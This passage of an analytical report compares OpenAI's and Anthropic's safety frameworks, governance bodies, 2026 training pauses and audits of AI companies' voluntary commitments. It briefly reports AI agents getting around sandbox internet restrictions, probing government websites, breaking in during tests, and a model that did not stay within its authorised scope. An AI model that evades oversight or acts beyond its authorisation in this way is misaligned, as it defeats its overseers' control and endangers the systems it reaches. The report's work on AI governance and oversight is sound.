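| Harm it is meant to prevent | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Risks with defined levels | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Manipulation of the public | Not among the tracked risks | Listed, but with no defined levels |
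| Models covered | Includes models used only inside OpenAI | Mainly released models, and internal ones in some cases |
| Response to the most dangerous level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | Do not release the model unless safeguards make the risk acceptable |
| Who decides | The Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends, leadership decides, and the SSC oversees | The Safety Advisory Group gives advice; material changes to the framework go to the SSC |
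| Outside experts | A commitment to work with them on testing, according to Not For Private Gain | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, with material changes published within 30 days |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own published framework. OpenAI has named the newer document as its framework under that law, so breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework would probably not lead to a fine.

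Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one, and OpenAI's documents support most of its specific criticisms. For example, both frameworks define the top level for cyberattacks almost identically, but only the older one, the Preparedness Framework, includes an instruction to halt development. However, the group's summary omits that OpenAI had promised to halt development only until it had specified suitable safeguards. The newer framework also keeps part of this rule, since approval for continued development depends on acceptable risk.

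"Watered-down" is a less fair description of how the newer framework treats harm. Its threshold of 50 deaths is far lower than the thousands in the Preparedness Framework, and it covers some risks that OpenAI had dropped from its main policy. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The newer framework lists manipulation again, although OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Because the framework doesn't define an unacceptable level of manipulation, a regulator would struggle to show that a model OpenAI had released was too manipulative.

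OpenAI says it uses both documents. When it published the newer one, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires. That is consistent with its decision to pause work under the older framework in the following months. But OpenAI can drop the practices that the law doesn't require without being fined.

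The Preparedness Framework also leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) analyses which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and concludes that it guarantees no protective measures. One reason to agree is that OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The SSC could overrule those leaders under the 2025 agreements, but the framework predates the agreements and describes the committee's role only as oversight.

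The Hugging Face attack shows how much the exact wording could matter. OpenAI's newer framework lists, among its security measures, running models in isolated environments with restricted internet access by default. OpenAI published this on 28 May 2026, when its agents were already getting around such limits. A regulator could ask whether OpenAI was following its own framework. OpenAI could reply that a control can fail without anyone breaking a promise, and that the framework mainly covers released models. But the framework also covers some internal models where the risk comes from "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which fairly describes what the agents did.

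Even if OpenAI lost that argument, a single $1 million fine would be tiny for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. The law may affect OpenAI more by damaging its reputation, particularly before a stock-market listing. In February, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation.

### Astra and the training pauses

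OpenAI's most advanced models began to approach the framework's highest level within weeks of the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, an unreleased model. Broadly, a model at this level can attack many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI wrote that it had reached this conclusion the night before.

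On 18 August, OpenAI said that all work on GPT-6 Astra had to meet its strictest security requirements. Some training and testing already did, but a significant number of tasks would stay paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and gave the model a Critical cyber rating on 1 September. It released the model to the first customers on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

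Whether OpenAI followed its own framework depends on what counts as having "specified" the safeguards. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising, because it had promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level but rated Astra Critical without doing so. OpenAI could answer that it had specified safeguards, including isolated test environments and extra monitoring, and that the rule on halting development doesn't require them to appear in the framework. This defence is stronger for September than for early August, when some Astra work continued while OpenAI was still preparing its new measures.

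Managers probably made the August decisions, because the framework leaves such decisions to leadership. They were following a rule the company had written before its restructuring, which counts in favour of the framework. Outside pressure may also have influenced the decisions. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack 17 days before its announcement about Astra, and it cited the attack as one reason for adopting new safeguards.

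OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it later said it had stopped training and evaluation to work on safety and security, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Press accounts differ on the cause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent had evaded restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

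Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during internal tests. The SSC can stop a release for this reason, but the reported explanation does not show whether the committee did so or managers acted before it had to.

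| Decision in 2026 | Role of the SSC | Role of management | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August pauses on Astra work | Not known | Probably decided, under the company's framework | Strong after the Hugging Face attack |
| September pause | Not known | Presented the pause as the company's own choice | California was already investigating the attack |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Had the power to order it; not known whether it did | May have decided on the basis of internal tests | Possible, but the reported reason was the test results |

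These pauses are stronger evidence of commitment than anything OpenAI wrote in the same period, because they delayed products it wanted to sell. They are weaker evidence that its legal structure works, because Anthropic, which has a different structure, also paused some of its work that summer. A shared fear of accidents may explain both companies' behaviour.

In an essay published around 30 November, OpenAI proposed that it and other developers should pass successive capability thresholds only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, where lower is better, the score fell from about 0.99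 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for recent models. Developers train on different data and divide text up differently, so comparing their scores may be difficult.

The proposal is for a shared limit that would slow every developer, so no developer would fall behind by complying. The Charter's promise to assist a rival that is ahead, by contrast, requires OpenAI to give up its own position whatever other developers do. The shared limit would probably protect the public better if other developers agreed to it, but it would provide no protection if they refused.

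In the same essay, OpenAI wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can still monitor their models. Not For Private Gain cites a September press report that Astra uses a technique making it cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. If the report is correct, OpenAI had already made the trade-off its essay warns about.

### How the agreements stand in December 2026

Not For Private Gain checked all 20 commitments the two attorneys general had obtained. On 3 September it rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight. It called three "potentially noncompliant" and one partly met, and could not yet judge the other three. Even this critic identified no definite breach. The eight presumptions are less reassuring because they mostly concern things outsiders can't see, such as the committee's contract and the directors' meetings with the attorneys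 general.

| Matter | Latest confirmed position |
|---|---|
| Second nonprofit-only director | Paul Christiano, appointed on 9 September |
| First annual report on the mission | Due in about late October; unpublished on 3 September |
| Updated Preparedness Framework | Promised on 18 August; unpublished on 3 September |
| Staff to support the SSC's oversight | None publicly known in early September |
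| Chief executive of the Foundation | Not appointed by early September |
| Committees of independent directors at the PBC | No public confirmation by early September |

Christiano's appointment made one of the group's main complaints out of date. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on the SSC and made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. If the committee's other members have not changed since November 2025, two of its five members now serve only the nonprofit, up from one of four. The three who also sit on the PBC's board can still outvote them.

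Christiano is unlikely to accept OpenAI's assurances easily. He thinks the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). He still advises the US government's AI testing centre, but will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any evaluation of models.

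The committee's members are part-time directors, so their staff support could matter as much as their votes. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it announced were for grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at Musk's trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The committee can rely on the company's safety staff, but they report to the managers the committee is supposed to check. The Foundation should be able to afford staff for the committee, since in March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

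Outside experts may provide some of this independent information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced that four research organisations, including METR, would work on the company's premises to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The programme's rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Like most of OpenAI's reforms since the attack, it is voluntary.

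OpenAI has also lost senior safety staff. Its head of safety systems announced in July that he was leaving, days before the attack on Hugging Face. His departure may have made the response harder, but it came too late to explain why staff missed the warning signs in May and June. *OpenAI Report Card*, relying on a careers blog, claims that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. However, its longer account spreads the closures over about two years and includes the superalignment team, which OpenAI dissolved in May 2024. The Preparedness team is more relevant because, according to this account, OpenAI dissolved it shortly before the attack.

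By early September, the California Attorney General's office had announced an investigation of the attack. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards. Neither the investigation nor the demand shows that OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI has asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 by requiring shutdown controls and independent audits, which would make some of its voluntary measures compulsory for both OpenAI and its competitors.

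### What a listing could change

In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, to both of its boards. Both men's companies are significant customers of OpenAI. By Not For Private Gain's count, their appointments brought the number of Foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market to six out of ten, before Christiano joined. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the appointments with the company's possible stock market listing. In August OpenAI's finance chief told staff that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

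A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to create other shares with a vote on directors, or to change its charter in a way that harms the Foundation's special shares. But the Foundation might agree to give up some of its rights to make the listing more attractive. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's rights and the SSC's contract will survive a listing, and to publish any approval the Foundation gives.

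Selling new shares would also dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake. Not For Private Gain estimates that this stake may already have fallen from 26% to 22.3% when OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, if all of that money bought new shares. The other stockholders would then need about 86% of the votes the Foundation doesn't hold, down from 90%, to remove a director against its wishes. OpenAI has also reportedly proposed that AI companies give the American government a 5% stake. If the Foundation supplied OpenAI's contribution from its own shares, the 86% would fall to about 81%. In either case, the Foundation would still choose the removed director's replacement.

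OpenAI will have to file a registration statement, as Anthropic did, before it can list its shares. It could be sued if the statement is misleading, which would give it a new reason to describe the SSC's powers accurately.

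## Laboratories that changed their commitments without changing owner

Nobody has bought Anthropic or changed its legal form, and its seven founders still control it jointly with its trust. In February 2026 it nevertheless dropped its best-known safety promise, a pledge to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Google DeepMind and xAI have also loosened their safety policies without a new controlling owner. These cases give a rough idea of how much commitments change when a company has not been sold.

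### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's charter obliges its directors to weigh the public benefit, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to choose directors who take that duty seriously. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that it elects three directors directly and nominates the fourth, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director. The founders are likely to control that committee. KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee.

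The trust can therefore count on three votes out of seven. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote lets them fill three other seats, and the seventh director has to be acceptable to both sides.

No single founder has the power at Anthropic that Musk has at xAI. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use their special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four can outvote the chief executive. If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, and the share disappears when it ends (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). The board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so outsiders will need longer to replace it. The commentator thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but thinks it looks more like a body for good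 corporate governance than for AI safety.

The terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can change without the trustees' agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects what Anthropic and its lawyers had disclosed about this. A large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers. The company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough, could sue to enforce the trust agreement. The published accounts left out the percentages, so outsiders could not tell whether a few big investors could amend the trust.

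According to thezvi, the employees who can join the founders in overruling the trust have their votes in a separate class of shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The staff with the most votes have therefore given up part of what they would gain from faster growth, which makes them less like the "superstakeholders" of amoral drift theory. They may still own plenty of other stock.

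### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other large developer had a safety framework. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, and each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. If a model's abilities required stronger safeguards than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training until the safeguards were adequate. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

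Anthropic had already adjusted the details several times. In October 2024 it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a much larger change. Anthropic replaced the fixed requirements with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

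The trust had no veto over this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under the previous version, the board approved changes to the policy and only consulted the trust. If the trustees had objected, their remedy would have been to replace directors.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. The argument is that if a rival builds an equally dangerous model a few months later, one company's pause delays the danger only by those months. The company that paused loses customers, staff, the chance to study the most capable models, and influence over regulation, and the least careful developers then set the pace. This reasoning is weaker for a company that is well ahead, because its pause would delay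 the danger for longer. That explains why Anthropic kept a condition about its lead.

Critics reply that the original pledge was valuable only because it applied under competitive pressure. Anthropic's founders knew about that pressure in 2023, having left OpenAI partly over safety. Stelling and colleagues add that if developers measure acceptable risk against their competitors, their standards can all fall together. If three developers are within two months of one another, each can truthfully claim that it has no significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR, who saw an early draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

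The critics have the stronger argument about the commitment itself. Outsiders can place little reliance on a promise that lapses when competitors are close, because competitors in this industry usually are close. Whether the public is less safe depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise even if that meant falling behind. Anthropic is not publicly known to have stopped training under that promise.

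### Costly decisions after the change

Anthropic made several decisions in 2026 that probably lost it money. In April it introduced Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, but initially gave access only to selected organisations for cybersecurity work. Its dispute with the Pentagon over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons also put its government business at risk. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that a court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour in August, but that an appeals court upheld a separate decision in September to designate it a supply-chain risk.

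The military dispute is strong evidence of commitment, because Anthropic held its position after the government had retaliated. However, it is less relevant to the abandoned pledge, which concerned how fast to build a model rather than how customers use it. The restricted release of Mythos is closer to the pledge, but a limited launch can also build a company's reputation or save scarce computing power, so Anthropic sacrificed less than the sales it gave up.

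The nearest thing to a pause came that summer. In late July, Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins during tests. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error.

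Anthropic paused this work after it had withdrawn its promise to pause, so someone who tracked only the policy would have predicted less caution that summer. But the pause lasted only weeks, covered part of the company's training and followed an embarrassing accident. OpenAI was also pausing some of its training at the time, which reduced Anthropic's risk of falling behind. The pause doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a model looked dangerous before anything had gone wrong and rivals kept training.

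### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic confidentially submitted draft listing documents on 1 June 2026, a little over three months after it adopted version 3.0. Someone could suspect from the timing that it dropped the pledge to make its shares easier to sell to the public. The dates alone can't establish that, because the company was also raising $30 billion privately that February and faced strong competition throughout.

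Anthropic warns in the documents that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit reports a similar warning that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities. Anthropic also told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. Such warnings make it harder for a shareholder to sue later over a costly delay. They are weak evidence that Anthropic intends to delay anything, because lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

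Thezvi, who read the filing closely, thinks it understates both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He points out that the business plan relies on using AI to speed up the development of better AI. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

The filing also qualifies what Amodei had been telling the public. In a 12 September essay quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down alone. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors did, but the rest of the plan had to cover the whole industry. On listing day, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and set no condition about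 rivals, so Anthropic cannot act on both statements if its competitors refuse to slow down.

The founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, which reduces their personal interest in the share price but still leaves them a large one. Amodei's roughly 245 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so he would keep about $4 billion of that.

### Other policies that moved

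Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two other developers' frameworks. Between its February 2025 draft and its final version in August, xAI changed "would" to "may" in many of its commitments. The draft promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, but the final version said only that xAI "may notify" them. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released between the two versions, had exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability. xAI merged with X during those months, but Musk controlled both companies.

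Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision added new risks but made some old commitments harder to check. One danger level had covered models that could make AI research progress about twice as fast as in 2020–2024. DeepMind changed this to substantially faster than "historical rates". The earlier version named three internal councils, while the later one mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no published explanation for these changes, whereas Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length. They caution that a company can simplify its public text while its internal practice improves.

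Three of the leading developers added a similar clause within a year of one another:

| Developer | When it first let rivals' conduct affect its own safeguards | Who controlled it | Change of owner or legal form at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024, extended in February 2026 | Its stockholders and trust | None |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Its nonprofit | None, though it was planning to restructure |
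| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Google, since 2014 | None |

The three companies had different owners and legal forms, but they all competed with one another. Google also deleted its weapons pledge in this period without a change of owner.

### Two audits of AI companies' promises

Individual changes may be unrepresentative, so it helps to compare many companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that made the eight White House commitments in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models before release. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues. The team counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published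 by the end of 2024. A "no" can therefore mean either that a company broke its commitment or that it kept the commitment but published no evidence of doing so.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. Wang and colleagues give the average for this as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The difference matches the effect of Palantir's score, which they count as zero in one place and full marks in another. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report faults, at 34%. The highest average for any area, 92% for labelling AI-made images and sound, is misleading because companies that made neither usually received full marks.

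Stelling and colleagues assessed published policies rather than conduct. They scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria borrowed from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Firm promises scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do.

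Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could score much higher using policies that already exist. Nine of the 12 developers scored zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%.

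These figures have limitations. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the pledge to pause. SaferAI, which carried out the study, had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Rankings also depend on what the assessors count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers other safety practices, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%.

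### Why the audits cannot isolate a sale

Neither study was designed to compare companies that had changed owner with those that had not. In the White House sample, the nearest case to a change of owner is Inflection, which scored 37%, while the other six companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 74%. But Microsoft hired away Inflection's staff without buying the company, and nobody had scored it before the deal, so it is unknown whether its score fell. The other six were also much larger or better funded, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes advice on safety. The eight companies that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%, not far above Inflection's score.

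Inflection's last place could also be due to chance. If the deal had made no difference and each of the seven July signatories had been equally likely to come last, Inflection would still have done so one time in seven.

In the study of frameworks, Google DeepMind is the only leading laboratory owned by an outside buyer. It ranked fifth of 12, slightly above the median. Google bought it a decade before it published a framework, so it has no score from before the acquisition. OpenAI's framework dated from before its recapitalisation, and xAI had the same controller throughout.

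A rough formula shows how many companies a fair comparison would need:

companies in each group ≈ 16 × (spread of scores ÷ difference to detect)²

The spread here is the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average. It was 19.5 points in the White House study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, researchers would need about 60 companies that had been sold and 60 that had not. A 20-point effect would require about 15 of each. There are too few frontier developers, especially ones that have been sold, for either comparison.

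The governance scores are slight evidence that ownership matters. Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%, while xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind scored between 12% and 16%. Anthropic and OpenAI had set up special bodies to check their managers, while the other three answered to a dominant shareholder or a parent company. Independent developers may therefore write more safety powers into their rules. But the scores compare different companies at one moment, and a body such as Anthropic's trust earns marks for existing even if it never opposes anything.

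Repeating the scoring would be more useful. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their method fixed, and Anthropic and OpenAI began with nearly equal scores of 34% and 33%. Comparing new scores for both with DeepMind's would at least show whether policies changed more at companies that had recently restructured.

### Competition and money as rival explanations

*AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects written after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, argues that the cost of building models pushes safety-minded laboratories to behave like ordinary companies, because a developer that needs something like $100 billion must either look normal to investors or belong to a company that already has the money. The essay predicted that Anthropic would eventually face the tensions that had split OpenAI. It also expected other laboratories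 to sell themselves, which Anthropic has avoided doing.

Anthropic's finances show how this pressure can work without a new owner. It raised $124 million in its first large funding round in 2021. By the time it listed, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. About $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. If Anthropic paused training, it would still earn revenue from its existing models, but it would also still owe these payments, and customers might leave for rivals' newer models. It could afford a pause of several weeks far more easily than one of a year.

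If commitments weaken about as quickly at developers that nobody has bought, competition and the need for money explain more of the change than ownership does. The similar clauses about rivals support this, as does the order of events at xAI and OpenAI, where some safety promises failed before any sale or recapitalisation. The evidence is better on the direction of change than on its speed, because nobody has measured how much each developer's commitments weakened per year. Changes also differ in importance, and a single dropped pledge at Anthropic may matter more than a dozen changes from "would" to "may".

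Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because investors can also influence a company without buying it. Google and Amazon have no general vote at Anthropic, but according to thezvi, it must pay them about $111 billion and $110 billion respectively for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. When Anthropic listed, it also sold $26 billion of shares privately to six companies that supply chips or computing power, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Resource dependence theory would predict that such suppliers have influence, but no public evidence shows that any of them asked Anthropic to drop its pledge.

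Investors' influence on independent developers affects any comparison with sold ones. In the earlier example, a sold developer's commitment falls by three points and an independent one's by two, so the sale appears to account for one point. But if investors caused one of the two points the independent developer lost, competition accounts for only one. Outside money, whether from owners or investors, then accounts for two of the three points the sold developer lost.

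Anthropic could also reverse course more easily than a laboratory that has been sold. Its founders believe in the original mission and, with the board's approval, could restore the pledge to pause. A buyer that had paid for faster products would have less reason to do so, and Google has not restored its weapons pledge although its staff have demanded it. Anthropic has already gone further than it had to by accepting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Founder control does not guarantee that commitments last, since Musk used his to remove xAI's public-benefit status. At Anthropic, it keeps a reversal possible until the founders leave. After that, the trustees would have to find directors willing to reverse course.
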